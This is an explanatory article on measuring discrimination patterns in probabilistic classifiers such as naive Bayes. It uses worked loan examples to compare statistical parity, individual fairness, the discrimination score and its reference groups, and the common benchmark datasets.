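# Discrimination patterns in probabilistic classifiers: how they are defined, measured, counted and ranked

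## What is a probabilistic classifier, and what do the usual fairness tests compare?

A probabilistic classifier is a statistical model that takes the recorded facts of a case, called features, and returns a probability for each possible outcome, whereas an ordinary classifier returns only a predicted outcome. Here the outcome is a decision about a person, and d denotes the favourable decision, the one the person would want, such as a loan or release before trial. Some features are sensitive attributes, such as sex, race or age, on which unequal treatment is a legal or moral concern.

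Most fairness tests assume that the model has a complete record of every person. Choi, Farnadi and colleagues (2019) dropped that assumption in *Learning Fair Naive Bayes Classifiers by Discovering and Eliminating Discrimination Patterns*. They looked for discrimination patterns, which can involve any number of a person's features. A combination of features is a discrimination pattern if learning the person's sensitive attributes, in addition to whatever else is known, changes the probability of the favourable decision by more than a set amount. This definition requires a model that can make predictions from incomplete records.

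### One model, many classifiers

Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 past loan applications, which show whether each applicant had a steady job and whether they were already paying off another loan. The loan scenario is invented, but the probabilities behind the counts come from an abstract example in *What to Expect of Classifiers?* (2019) by Khosravi, Liang and colleagues.

| Steady job | Other loan | Approved | Refused | Share approved |
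|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 180 | 75 | 0.71 |
| yes | no | 220 | 75 | 0.75 |
| no | yes | 45 | 175 | 0.20 |
| no | no | 55 | 175 | 0.24 |

The bank approved 500 of the 1,000 applicants, so the probability of approval for an applicant who hands in a blank form is P(d) = 0.5. It approved 400 of the 550 applicants with a steady job, so the conditional probability of approval given a steady job, written P(d | steady job), is 400/550, or about 0.73. Conditioning on a fact means counting only the applicants who match it.

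Dividing all eight counts by 1,000 gives a joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of features and decision. A joint distribution is enough to deal with gaps. Suppose an applicant with a steady job leaves the question about other loans blank. Among people with steady jobs, 255 of 550 have another loan and 295 do not, so the model takes the predictions for the two possible answers and weights each by how common that answer is: 0.71 × 0.46 + 0.75 × 0.54 = 0.73. That is the figure the direct count gave. In general, with o for the observed features and m for the possible values of the missing ones,

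P(d | o) = Σₘ P(d | o, m) × P(m | o).

Khosravi and colleagues describe a joint distribution as containing a separate classifier for each subset of observed features. Two features have four subsets (both, only the first, only the second, and neither), and each additional feature doubles the number, so a model with 20 features contains just over a million classifiers.

Many common classifiers cannot handle missing features on their own. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability, needs a value for every feature because it contains no information about how the features are distributed. The usual remedy is to fill in a substitute, such as the average, but this distorts the result. Khosravi and colleagues show that if every way of completing the record would put the probability above one half, filling in averages gives a probability that is too high, even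 when the features are independent of each other.

Two joint distributions can behave the same on complete records and differently on partial ones. The same paper gives a second distribution that agrees with the first, up to rounding, on all four rows of the table, so an auditor who tried only complete records could not tell the two models apart. In loan terms, the second distribution's overall approval rate is 0.36 instead of 0.5. For an applicant who reports another loan and leaves the job question blank, the first distribution gives an approval probability of 0.47 and the second gives 0.35.

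### Naive Bayes and the odds rule

A full joint table becomes impractical to fill as the number of features grows. With 20 yes/no features and a yes/no decision, it has more than two million cells, far more than the number of people in most datasets. Naive Bayes is a model that avoids this problem by making the strong assumption that the features are independent of each other given the decision. The loan table satisfies this assumption. Among approved applicants, 45% of those with a steady job have another loan (180 of 400), and so do 45% of those without one (45 of 100). Among refused applicants, the share is 50% in both groups. Under this assumption, the model needs only P(d) and two numbers for each yes/no feature, which makes 41 numbers for 20 features.

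Predictions then follow a simple rule, which is easiest to state in odds. The odds of approval are the probability of approval divided by the probability of refusal. Each observed feature value x multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, P(x | d) / P(x | not d), which measures how strongly that value points to the favourable decision:

odds(d | x₁, …, xₙ) = odds(d) × [P(x₁ | d) / P(x₁ | not d)] × … × [P(xₙ | d) / P(xₙ | not d)].

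For an applicant with a steady job and another loan, the odds of approval start at 1, because half of all applicants got their loan. Of the approved applicants, 80% have a steady job, compared with 30% of the refused, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.3, or about 2.67. Another loan is held by 45% of the approved and 50% of the refused, a ratio of 0.9, which counts slightly against the applicant. Multiplying these gives odds of 2.4, or a probability of 2.4/3.4 = 0.71, as in the first row of the table. If the applicant leaves a question blank, the calculation omits that factor.

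Naive Bayes can therefore classify partial records quickly, in time proportional to the number of features. Logistic regression is much harder to use this way. Khosravi and colleagues proved that averaging an arbitrary logistic regression over the missing features is NP-hard, even when the features follow a naive Bayes distribution. This means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

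The assumption is usually false. Suppose the bank's form also asked about a regular salary, and everyone with a steady job had one. For an applicant with a steady job, the second answer would add no information, but naive Bayes would still multiply the odds by 2.67 a second time. If nothing else were on file, the applicant's probability would rise from 0.73 to 0.88. Errors of that size could create a difference between two groups of people or hide one, so they matter for fairness as well as accuracy. Selvam, Van den Broeck and Choi (2022), in *Certifying Fairness of Probabilistic Circuits*, consider naive Bayes generally too restrictive to fit real populations.

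### Comparing groups and comparing individuals

Statistical parity, the first of the two usual tests, compares whole groups defined by one attribute. A model satisfies it if the favourable decision is equally probable in each group, so that for a sensitive attribute with values s and not s, P(d | s) = P(d | not s). In practice, people report how far a model is from parity as the difference between the two probabilities or as their ratio. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) write in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* that the test is attractive because anyone can check it without making assumptions about the population. Related tests compare error rates, for example by checking whether people who would repay a loan are equally likely to get one in each group, which requires knowing who would have repaid.

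Parity alone does not prevent deliberate discrimination. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes a firm that selects from all groups at equal rates but deliberately picks unqualified members of a minority, to build a case against hiring from that minority later. The paper proposes individual fairness, which requires that similar people get similar treatment. Any two people are assigned a distance from 0 (alike for the purpose at hand) to 1, and their probabilities of approval may differ by no more than that distance. For two applicants at distance 0.1, the probabilities may differ by at most ten percentage points.

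Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the distance between people is among the hardest parts of their scheme. They imagine that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and that it would be public and open to revision. A cruder version of the test avoids this problem by counting two people as similar when all their non-sensitive features match. It then checks that people with complete records who differ only in sensitive features, such as sex or race, get similar probabilities. Choi and colleagues relate their own definition to this version and note that it cannot express subtler judgments of similarity.

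Neither test implies the other. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) includes a small hiring table in which men and women are both hired at a rate of 0.33, but some candidates fare worse than others who closely resemble them. Dwork and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which a minority makes up 10% of the population. 90% of its members have low credit scores, as do an equal number of people from the majority. If a lender shows everyone with a low score a poor offer and everyone else a good one, similar people get the same treatment, but 90% of the minority and only 10% of the majority see the poor offer. Whether that is unfair depends on whether one considers the credit score a fair basis for the offers.

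There is a further gap in statistical parity, which matters more for what follows. A model can pass on sex and pass on ethnicity and still treat one combination of the two very badly. The numbers in this table are invented:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 220 of 400 approved (55%) | 140 of 200 approved (70%) | 360 of 600 approved (60%) |
| Group B | 140 of 200 approved (70%) | 10 of 50 approved (20%) | 150 of 250 approved (60%) |
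| Both groups | 360 of 600 approved (60%) | 150 of 250 approved (60%) | 510 of 850 approved (60%) |

Men and women have the same approval rate, and so do the two ethnic groups, but only one in five women of group B gets a loan. At the general rate, 30 of these 50 women would get one, so they are 20 approvals short. The women of group A and the men of group B each have 20 more approvals than they would at the general rate, so the totals for women and for group B still match it. The men of group A are also 20 short, but among 400 people that is only five percentage points. A small combination can therefore have a very low approval rate while the rates of larger ones stay close to the general rate.

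Kearns and colleagues describe the most extreme case, a classifier that approves all black men and white women and nobody else. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, each sex and each race has an approval rate of 50%, but each combination has a rate of either 0 or 100%. They call this fairness gerrymandering, and they found similar though milder violations when they applied standard methods to real data. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), common fairness methods still frequently equalise results on each single attribute while leaving substantial violations for combinations of attributes.

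An individual fairness test might detect discrimination against the women of group B if their complete records match those of applicants who did better. The cruder version of the test doesn't cover an applicant who left half the form blank, because it compares only complete records, and the model may use a different one of its many embedded classifiers for her.

### The datasets

Most experiments on discrimination patterns use the same few public datasets, in roughly the form below. The figures come from Choi and colleagues, except those for Income, which come from Selvam and colleagues.

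| Dataset | Records | Sensitive features | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 48,834 | 4 | 3 |
| Adult | 32,561 | 4 | 9 |
| Income | 195,665 | 2 | 6 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 4 | 16 |

Researchers choose their datasets largely out of habit. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 558 papers on fairness and found Adult in 118, COMPAS in 81 and German credit in 35. The same three are still the most used in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025). All three have serious faults, and Fabris and colleagues advise scepticism towards any broad real-world claim based on them. They are better suited to showing how an algorithm behaves than how lenders or courts behave.

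COMPAS is a commercial risk score for criminal defendants. The dataset of the same name comes from the news organisation ProPublica, which collected records from Broward County, Florida, to audit the score. The task is to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, but the data record re-arrest, which depends partly on whom the police choose to arrest. In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) argue that data without ground truth make a poor benchmark. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that a processing mistake left too large a share of reoffenders in some of ProPublica's files.

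The Adult dataset holds answers to a 1994 US Census Bureau survey, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) showed that about 76% of all people in the dataset earned less than this threshold, compared with 88% of Black people and 89% of women. It also showed that changing the threshold substantially changed the measured unfairness.

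Income is the successor that Ding and colleagues proposed under the name ACSIncome. It keeps the $50,000 threshold but uses a newer and much larger census survey. The version in the table has as many records as the 2018 California extract in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023). Researchers commonly ignore the survey's weights, and *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) warns that the results may then not represent the population.

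The German credit dataset describes people who took out loans at a bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975, and the task is to predict whether they paid every instalment on time. Its worst fault is that it combines sex, a sensitive attribute, with marital status in a single code. One value of that code covers women who are married, separated or divorced as well as single men. Many papers extract sex from the code anyway, and Fabris and colleagues regard those papers' results as noisy at best.

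## What is a discrimination pattern?

Statistical parity and the cruder version of individual fairness can both miss unequal treatment that appears only when a record is incomplete. Choi and colleagues' definition covers every record, however incomplete, by comparing the prediction that uses certain sensitive values with the prediction that leaves them out.

Take any record and divide its known values into two parts. The first part, x, holds the values of one or more sensitive attributes. The second part, y, is the context. It holds all the other known values and may be empty. The discrimination score is

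Δ(x, y) = P(d | x, y) − P(d | y).

The pair (x, y) is a discrimination pattern if the absolute value of its score exceeds a threshold δ, which the auditor sets between 0 and 1. A model is δ-fair if it has no discrimination pattern at that threshold. Choi and colleagues explain the score as the change in the prediction caused by disclosing sensitive attributes. A negative score means disclosure lowers the probability of the favourable decision. A pair with a positive score above δ is also a pattern, so the definition covers favouritism too. The score compares the subgroup with everyone in context y, including the subgroup itself, though other reference groups are possible.

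The context can contain sensitive values too. In the invented loan table of the previous section, the bank approved 60% of all applicants but only 20% of the women of group B. An auditor can examine these women in three ways:

- With x = (woman, group B) and an empty context, the score is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4.
- With x = woman and group B as the context, the score measures what sex adds once the model knows the applicant's ethnicity. Group B as a whole has an approval rate of 60%, so this score is also −0.4.
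- With x = group B and woman as the context, the score is −0.4 again, because women as a whole also have a rate of 60%.

Sex alone and ethnicity alone each score zero. A δ-fair model must pass on all of these pairs, so this bank's model fails at any threshold below 0.4.

### The two special cases

When the context is empty, the score is P(d | x) − P(d), and keeping it small approximates statistical parity. The match is inexact partly because statistical parity compares the two groups with each other, while the score compares each group with the whole population. If one group's rate is δ above the overall rate and the other's is δ below it, the two rates differ by 2δ. Selvam and colleagues therefore write that a δ-fair model satisfies statistical parity at some threshold that depends on δ. A model that satisfies statistical parity need not be δ-fair, because parity doesn't limit the scores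 in other contexts.

Because x can combine several sensitive attributes, the empty context also covers the small combinations at issue in fairness gerrymandering. Choi and colleagues point out that the guarantee extends to any group made up of these combinations, such as "women of group A and men of group B". The approval rate of a merged group is a weighted average of its parts' rates, so if every part's rate is within δ of the overall rate, the merged group's rate is too.

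At the other extreme, x contains every sensitive attribute and y contains every other feature. The people in context y can then differ only in their sensitive attributes, and a small score means that none of them is far from the group's average. Choi and colleagues equate this with the cruder version of individual fairness and add that it limits the difference between two such people to δ. But the definition again gives a limit of 2δ, because the two people could each be δ away from the average in opposite directions.

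### A worked example

Choi and colleagues illustrate the definition with a small naive Bayes model. It has one sensitive attribute, with the values x and not-x, and two other features, with the values y1 or not-y1 and y2 or not-y2. The overall probability of a favourable decision is P(d) = 0.2. The remaining numbers are these:

| Value | Probability given d | Probability given not d | Likelihood ratio |
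|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| not-x | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| y1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 |
| not-y1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| y2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.67 |
| not-y2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.29 |

For a person whose record shows only y1, the odds start at 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and y1 multiplies them by 7, giving 1.75, or a probability of 1.75/2.75 = 0.636. If the person also discloses not-x, the odds fall to 1.75 × 0.4 = 0.7 and the probability falls to 0.7/1.7 = 0.412. The score of (not-x, y1) is therefore −0.225.

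Each of the two non-sensitive features can be present, absent or blank, so there are nine contexts. Each context has one score for each of the two sensitive values, which makes 18 scores. The table lists the contexts in order of P(d | y). The scores come from unrounded probabilities, so some differ in the last digit from what the rounded columns would give.

| Context y | P(d \| y) | P(d \| x, y) | Score of x | P(d \| not-x, y) | Score of not-x |
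|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not-y1, not-y2 | 0.023 | 0.037 | +0.013 | 0.009 | −0.014 |
| not-y2 | 0.067 | 0.103 | +0.036 | 0.028 | −0.039 |
| not-y1 | 0.077 | 0.118 | +0.041 | 0.032 | −0.045 |
| not-y1, y2 | 0.182 | 0.262 | +0.080 | 0.082 | −0.100 |
| empty | 0.200 | 0.286 | +0.086 | 0.091 | −0.109 |
| y1, not-y2 | 0.333 | 0.444 | +0.111 | 0.167 | −0.167 |
| y2 | 0.400 | 0.516 | +0.116 | 0.211 | −0.189 |
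| y1 | 0.636 | 0.737 | +0.100 | 0.412 | **−0.225** |
| y1, y2 | 0.824 | 0.882 | +0.058 | 0.651 | −0.172 |

Choi and colleagues set δ at 0.2. With an empty context the absolute scores are 0.086 and 0.109, so the model passes the approximate parity test, and it also passes on all eight complete records. But it is not 0.2-fair, because (not-x, y1) is a discrimination pattern. An auditor who tested only whole groups and complete records would have missed this pattern.

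The paper by Choi and colleagues wrongly gives 0.167, at (not-x, y1, not-y2), as the largest absolute score on a complete record. The score at (not-x, y1, y2) is 0.172. Choi (2022) repeats the error in *Probabilistic Reasoning for Fair and Robust Decision Making*. It does not affect the argument, since 0.172 is still below 0.2.

Whether the model is individually fair at a tolerance of 0.2 depends more on whether people are compared with each other or with the average. Two people who both have y1 and not-y2 but differ in the sensitive attribute get probabilities of 0.444 and 0.167. These are 0.278 apart, although each is within 0.2 of the average of 0.333. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) uses the direct comparison. Under its definition, a model violates individual fairness if two records that differ only in protected attributes get outputs further apart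 than a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.2, the example would fail in two of the four complete contexts: this one, and the one with y1 and y2, where the gap is 0.231.

### Why a partial record can have the largest score

The half-filled record has the largest score, while the blank form and the complete one both pass, because a likelihood ratio multiplies the odds but the score measures a difference in probability. Disclosing not-x always multiplies the odds by 0.4. If the favourable decision is already very unlikely, this lowers the probability only slightly, as in the first row of the table, where it falls from 0.023 to 0.009. If the decision is almost certain, the odds are so high that the probability stays high even after this reduction. Disclosing not-x therefore changes the probability most when the rest of the record leaves the decision uncertain.

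Choi and colleagues derive this from a formula for the score in a naive Bayes model. Writing γ for P(d | y), α for P(x | d) and β for P(x | not d), with x here standing for any sensitive values,

Δ(x, y) = αγ / (αγ + β(1 − γ)) − γ.

The context enters the formula only through γ, so two people with different records get the same score for the same sensitive value if their records make the favourable decision equally probable. If α and β are different and nonzero, the score is zero at γ = 0 and γ = 1 and has a single peak in between.

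For not-x, the peak is at a probability of about 0.61. The context y1 gives 0.636, which is very close to the peak, while the empty context gives 0.2, which is well below it. Adding the last feature to y1 moves the probability away from the peak, to 0.824 with y2 or 0.333 with not-y2. For x, the peak is at about 0.44, which is why its largest score, +0.116, is in the context y2, where the probability is 0.4.

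The way the model handles a blank feature also explains why the partial record is worse than both of its completions. When the second feature is blank, the model averages over its two possible values, and adding not-x to the record changes the weights in that average. For a person with y1, the probability of y2 is 0.62 before the sensitive value is added. It drops to 0.51 with not-x, because not-x makes a refusal more likely and people who are refused have y2 less often. Had the weights stayed the same, the probability of a favourable decision would have fallen by 0.17, about as much as on the complete records. The remaining drop of about 0.05 comes from the model's lower estimate of a feature that the person never reported.

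A complete record removes this second effect but does not necessarily help the person. Someone with not-x and y1 who reports not-y2 no longer belongs to a discrimination pattern at 0.2, but their probability of a favourable decision falls from 0.412 to 0.167. The score measures how much the sensitive value influences this probability, not how high the probability is.

The score also doesn't directly measure the effect on the final decision. Suppose a bank approves everyone whose probability is above one half. Disclosing not-x in context y1 would turn an approval into a refusal. Disclosing x in context y2 raises the probability from 0.400 to 0.516, a score of only 0.116, and turns a refusal into an approval. But in context (y1, y2), not-x has a larger absolute score, 0.172, and the applicant gets the loan either way.

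### Blank answers and proxies

The definition treats a blank as the absence of information. P(d | y) is an average over everyone in context y, whether or not they would answer the sensitive question. But real applicants may have reasons for answering or leaving it blank. In the example, a person with y1 gains ten percentage points by disclosing x and loses more than 22 by disclosing not-x. If applicants knew this, those with x would answer and those with not-x would leave the question blank. A bank that noticed this could treat a blank as a sign of not-x, so leaving the question blank would no longer protect applicants.

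Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2022), in *I Prefer Not To Say*, studied this problem using the example of a health insurer that offers customers an optional fitness app. People who use such devices tend to exercise more, so the insurer can infer something about the fitness of a customer who declines. In the paper's experiments, people who withheld data could get predictions, such as insurance quotes, that were on average almost 20% worse than their other data justified. The paper's remedy is to give these people the best estimate for anyone with the same basic features, whether or not they shared the optional data. For a probability, that estimate is P(d | y), which is also the reference quantity in the discrimination score. The score therefore describes a model that already follows this rule. If a system treats "prefer not to say" as an answer in its own right, an auditor would have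 to examine that answer separately.

Another difficulty is proxies, which are non-sensitive features, such as a postcode, that carry information about a sensitive one. The rule that people are similar when their non-sensitive attributes are identical is too permissive for this reason, according to *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024). Suppose a lender approves 80% of applicants from one district and 20% from another, regardless of ethnicity. There are two equally large ethnic groups. 90% of the first group lives in the first district and 10% in the second, and the reverse is true of the second group. When the record is complete, ethnicity doesn't change the approval probability because the postcode already determines it, so every score is zero. When the postcode is missing, the approval probability is 0.74 for the first group and 0.26 for the second, compared with 0.5 overall, so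 the scores are +0.24 and −0.24.

A proxy can thus be visible in partial records but not in complete ones. The definition does not determine whether the postcode is an acceptable basis for the decision. The size of the effect also depends on where people live. Choi notes that a feature that looks harmless in one population may be a problematic proxy in another.

### True outcomes, similarity and causes

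The discrimination score is calculated without using what people would actually have done, such as whether they would have repaid a loan. A model can therefore have a score of zero everywhere and still make more mistakes about one group. Suppose a lender approves all applicants with a steady job and no others. Of 100 men and 100 women, 50 of each have a steady job, so learning an applicant's sex never changes the probability of approval. Suppose 50 of each would also repay. If all 50 of those men have steady jobs but only 25 of those women do, the lender approves every man who would repay but only half of the women who would.

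A model with equal error rates can also have discrimination patterns. Selvam and colleagues found models of the COMPAS data that passed a test for equal error rates and still had hundreds of patterns. Choi and colleagues consider it an advantage that their definition does not use true outcomes, because it still applies where the outcome is hard to observe or has no clear meaning. The COMPAS data, for example, record re-arrest rather than reoffending. But without true outcomes, the definition cannot distinguish a sensitive value that makes predictions more accurate from one that makes them less accurate.

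Similarity is also all or nothing, since two people belong to the same context only if their known values match exactly. For numerical features, the match depends on how the analyst prepared the data. Selvam and colleagues, for instance, sorted numerical values into bands before training, so two people on either side of a boundary fall into different contexts, while two people at opposite ends of a band count as having the same value. Dwork and colleagues propose distances that could reflect such differences by degree. As an example, they cite a cardiology project that matches similar patients using evidence such as heart sounds, ECGs and physicians' reports. Their scheme could express δ-fairness on complete records by assigning a distance of 2δ to pairs of people who differ only in sensitive attributes and a distance of 1, which imposes no limit, to all other pairs.

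Finally, the discrimination score compares a classifier's predictions with and without information about a person's sex or race, while holding the context fixed. It does not measure what would happen if the person's sex or race were different. Causal definitions of fairness address that question by comparing the person with a hypothetical counterpart, whose job or address might also have turned out differently. Choi and colleagues make the same distinction, saying that causal approaches study the process in the world that produced an unfair decision, while theirs examines the effect of sensitive information on a known classifier. If employers had unfairly kept some women out of steady jobs, a score calculated among people with steady jobs would not include that harm.

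## With which reference group should a subgroup be compared?

The discrimination score compares a subgroup with everyone in its context, including the subgroup itself. An auditor could instead compare it with the rest of the context, or with the same record after changing the sensitive values, and could report a ratio instead of a difference. In the three-feature example, a person with not-x and y1 has a 0.412 probability of a favourable decision. The average is 0.636 for everyone in context y1 and 0.737 for those who have x. The comparisons give the following results, calculated from unrounded probabilities:

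| Measure for (not-x, y1) | Value |
|---|---|
| Difference from everyone in the context | −0.225 |
| Difference from those with x | −0.325 |
| Ratio to everyone in the context | 0.647 |
| Ratio to those with x | 0.559 |
| Odds ratio, compared with those with x | 0.25 |

### Everyone in the context, or everyone else?

The two differences are closely related. Write not-x for everyone in the context who lacks at least one of the values in x. The average for the context is then a weighted average of two rates:

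P(d | y) = P(x | y) × P(d | x, y) + (1 − P(x | y)) × P(d | not-x, y).

Subtracting both sides from P(d | x, y) gives

Δ(x, y) = (1 − P(x | y)) × [P(d | x, y) − P(d | not-x, y)].

The score is therefore the gap between the subgroup and everyone else, multiplied by everyone else's share of the context. In context y1, 31% of people have not-x and their gap is −0.325, so their score is 69% of that, or −0.225.

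A subgroup that makes up most of its context has a score close to zero even when the gap between it and everyone else is large. Suppose women are 90% of the applicants in some context, and a lender approves 40% of them and 80% of the men. The gap is 40 percentage points, but the overall approval rate is 44%, so the women's score is only −0.04, while the men's is +0.36. With two groups, the absolute scores always add up to the gap, so at least one of them is half the gap or more. A check for δ-fairness at 0.2 would catch this lender, but only through the men's score, so an auditor who searched only for negative scores would miss the problem.

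This happens in real data. *A Study of Top-K Measures for Discrimination Discovery* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2012) ranked the same subgroups in the German credit data by each difference and kept the top 1,000. The two lists had very few subgroups in common. The largest gap between a protected group and everyone else in its context was 0.589, but that subgroup did not make the top 1,000 when the reference group was everyone in the context. The last entry on that list had a difference of 0.076, so by the identity above, the missing subgroup must have made up at least 87% of its context.

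An auditor can also use the identity to calculate a rate that nobody has measured. *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery* (Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini) gives an example from the same data. In one context, 90% of all applicants and 100% of the national workers have a good credit rating. If half the applicants are foreign workers, 80% of them must have a good rating, so bad ratings are twice as common among foreign workers as among all applicants. If the share of foreign workers is only known to be between 49.5% and 50.5%, the paper's theorem guarantees that this ratio is at least 1.62. That bound is looser than necessary because the formula uses the lower share in one term and the higher share in another. Using the same share in both terms gives a ratio of at least 1.98.

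Comparing a subgroup with everyone else also has a drawback, because "everyone else" can include very different groups. In the invented loan table in the first section, the bank approved 55% of the men of group A and 64% of all other applicants, a gap of nine points. But those others include the women of group B, whose approval rate of 20% lowers the average. The remaining two groups each had a rate of 70%, 15 points above the men of group A.

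An analyst can avoid this by choosing a fixed reference group that they believe is favoured. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) does this in one step of a system that withholds doubtful predictions and passes them to a person. For each applicant it flags, the system finds the most similar people inside and outside a reference group, such as white men, and compares how often each set got the favourable outcome. The result depends on the analyst choosing the right group. In the loan table, an analyst who chose the men of group A would find the women of group B 35 points behind, although they are 50 points behind the groups with the highest rate.

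### Ratios and odds ratios

Ratios come from older research on detecting discrimination in records of past decisions. *Discrimination-aware data mining* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2008) introduced discriminatory classification rules, which have the form "if a person belongs to protected group x and has the features y, the bank refuses credit". A rule's confidence is the share of matching people whom the bank refused, or P(not d | x, y). *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2009) defined measures on the rule's contingency table, which counts refusals and approvals inside and outside the protected group.

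Three of the ratios used in this research are:

- Extended lift divides the subgroup's refusal rate by that of everyone in the context: P(not d | x, y) / P(not d | y).
- Selection lift divides it by the refusal rate of everyone else: P(not d | x, y) / P(not d | not-x, y).
- Odds lift divides the subgroup's odds of refusal by everyone else's odds.

For (not-x, y1) the refusal rate is 0.588, compared with 0.364 for everyone in the context and 0.263 for those with x. Extended lift is therefore 1.62, selection lift 2.24 and odds lift 4. Some later work, such as that of Lenders and colleagues, defines selection lift as a difference rather than a ratio. In their example, a model predicts a low income for 90% of Black people with a master's degree and 40% of other people with that degree, so the lift is 0.50.

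The contexts in this research contain no protected values. If an analyst lists both women and group B as protected, a rule about the women of group B compares them with all applicants who share their other features. The rule never compares them with group B alone or with women alone, which the discrimination score can do.

Even a small dataset produces a very large number of rules. Ruggieri and colleagues extracted 1.45 million rules from the 1,000 records of the German credit dataset. Each rule names a protected group and has a support of at least 1%, meaning that at least ten people match both its conditions and its outcome. Lowering the minimum support to 0.5% gave 6.4 million rules, and lowering it to 0.3% gave 20 million. The program had to check the lift of every rule, though most may not show any discrimination.

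Some of the highest lifts are calculated from only a few people. One context contains 18 people with large savings who had been in their jobs for one to four years. Two of them had a bad credit rating, and they were also the only people over 52. Ruggieri and colleagues treat a bad rating as a refusal by the bank, although the ratings record repayment. The refusal rate is therefore 100% for the older people and 11% for the whole context, which gives an extended lift of 9.

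A ratio also depends heavily on whether it counts approvals or refusals. The same paper describes a context of people who wanted a loan for a used car and had no checking account. Of the 13 whom the dataset codes as non-single women, 11 (85%) had a good rating, compared with 96% of the whole context, so their rate of good ratings was 0.88 times the average. But their rate of bad ratings was 15%, compared with less than 4%, which is 4.15 times the average. To address this, Ruggieri and colleagues also propose a stricter test that uses the larger of the two ratios.

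The three-feature example shows how far the measures can differ. Each row of this table compares people with not-x to other people in the same context. The ratios and the odds ratio use people with x as the reference group.

| Context y | Share with not-x | Score | Difference from x | Approval ratio | Refusal ratio | Odds ratio (approval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not-y1, not-y2 | 0.49 | −0.014 | −0.027 | 0.26 | 1.03 | 0.25 |
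| empty | 0.44 | −0.109 | −0.195 | 0.32 | 1.27 | 0.25 |
| y2 | 0.38 | −0.189 | −0.306 | 0.41 | 1.63 | 0.25 |
| y1 | 0.31 | −0.225 | −0.325 | 0.56 | 2.24 | 0.25 |
| y1, y2 | 0.25 | −0.172 | −0.231 | 0.74 | 2.95 | 0.25 |

The two ratios rank these five contexts in opposite orders. The approval ratio is most extreme in the first row, where almost nobody gets a favourable decision and the difference is less than three percentage points. The refusal ratio is most extreme in the last row, where most people get a favourable decision. The ratios also conflict on the German credit data. In their 2012 study, Pedreschi and colleagues found that the top 1,000 subgroups by refusal ratio left out one whose approval rate was only 43% of everyone else's, while the top 1,000 by approval ratio left out one whose refusal rate was almost eight times everyone else's. The choice of ratio also has legal consequences,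 because courts in different places favour different ratios.

The odds ratio avoids the problem, since swapping approvals and refusals only inverts it, from 0.25 to 4. In naive Bayes it is also the same in every context. Each feature multiplies the odds by its own likelihood ratio, so the context cancels out when one group's odds are divided by the other's, leaving 0.4/1.6 = 0.25. One number therefore describes the sensitive attribute's influence throughout the model. But it can't be used to identify the people who lose most from that influence, because the same odds ratio corresponds to a difference of 3 points in one context and 33 in another.

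The odds ratio limits how far apart two probabilities can be. For a given ratio, the gap is widest when the two odds are reciprocals. With an odds ratio of 4, those odds are 2 and 0.5, or probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, so the gap cannot exceed 1/3 in any context. If the larger odds are r times the smaller, the gap is at most (√r − 1)/(√r + 1). To rule out gaps above 0.2 in every possible context, an auditor would need r to be no more than 2.25. This shortcut doesn't work for other models, because their odds ratios can change from one context to the next.

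The choice of reference group also affects how many patterns the auditor finds. With a threshold of 0.2, the example has a pattern in only one context when the reference group is everyone. When the auditor compares people with not-x to people with x, the gap exceeds 0.2 in four of the nine contexts: y1, y2, and the two complete contexts that include y1.

### The same record with other sensitive values

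Another option is to take one person's record and try every other combination of sensitive values, keeping everything else fixed. Antonucci, Rossetto and Duvnjak (2025), in *On the Correlation Between Individual Fairness and Predictive Accuracy in Probabilistic Models*, call the largest resulting change in probability the record's fairness robustness level. Despite the name, a low level is good, because zero means that changing the sensitive values would not affect the prediction.

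When the only sensitive attribute has two values, this level is the absolute difference between the two groups. In the three-feature example, a person with y1 and not-y2 has a level of 0.278. The paper defines the measure only for complete records, but the same calculation for context y1 gives 0.325.

With more combinations, the measure uses the most extreme comparison instead of an average. Suppose the invented loan table were a model whose only features were sex and ethnicity. Women in group B have a score of −0.40 and are 42.5 points behind everyone else, but their fairness robustness level is 0.50, because their approval probability would rise from 20% to 70% if either value changed. The level for men in group A is 0.35, because their largest change is a fall from 55% to 20%. The measure has no sign, so a high level does not show that a person is worse off than others.

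This also means that people who share all their non-sensitive features can have different levels, here 0.35 and 0.50. Such people are guaranteed to have the same level only when there are two combinations of sensitive values, though Antonucci and colleagues write that they always do.

The comparison does not account for how common each combination is. The most extreme alternative may be one that hardly anyone in the context has, so the model's prediction for it would rest on very little data. Comparing with everyone in the context limits the influence of rare combinations, but it can hide a large gap between two small groups.

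Akash and colleagues count how many clearly different outcomes the combinations produce. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal bands and count the bands that contain predictions. If one record produces k different outcomes, the model is k-discriminant, and the set of outcomes is a discrimination cluster. With bands of width 0.1, the loan table's rates of 20%, 55% and 70% form three clusters. The three-feature example can have at most two, because its sensitive attribute has only two values.

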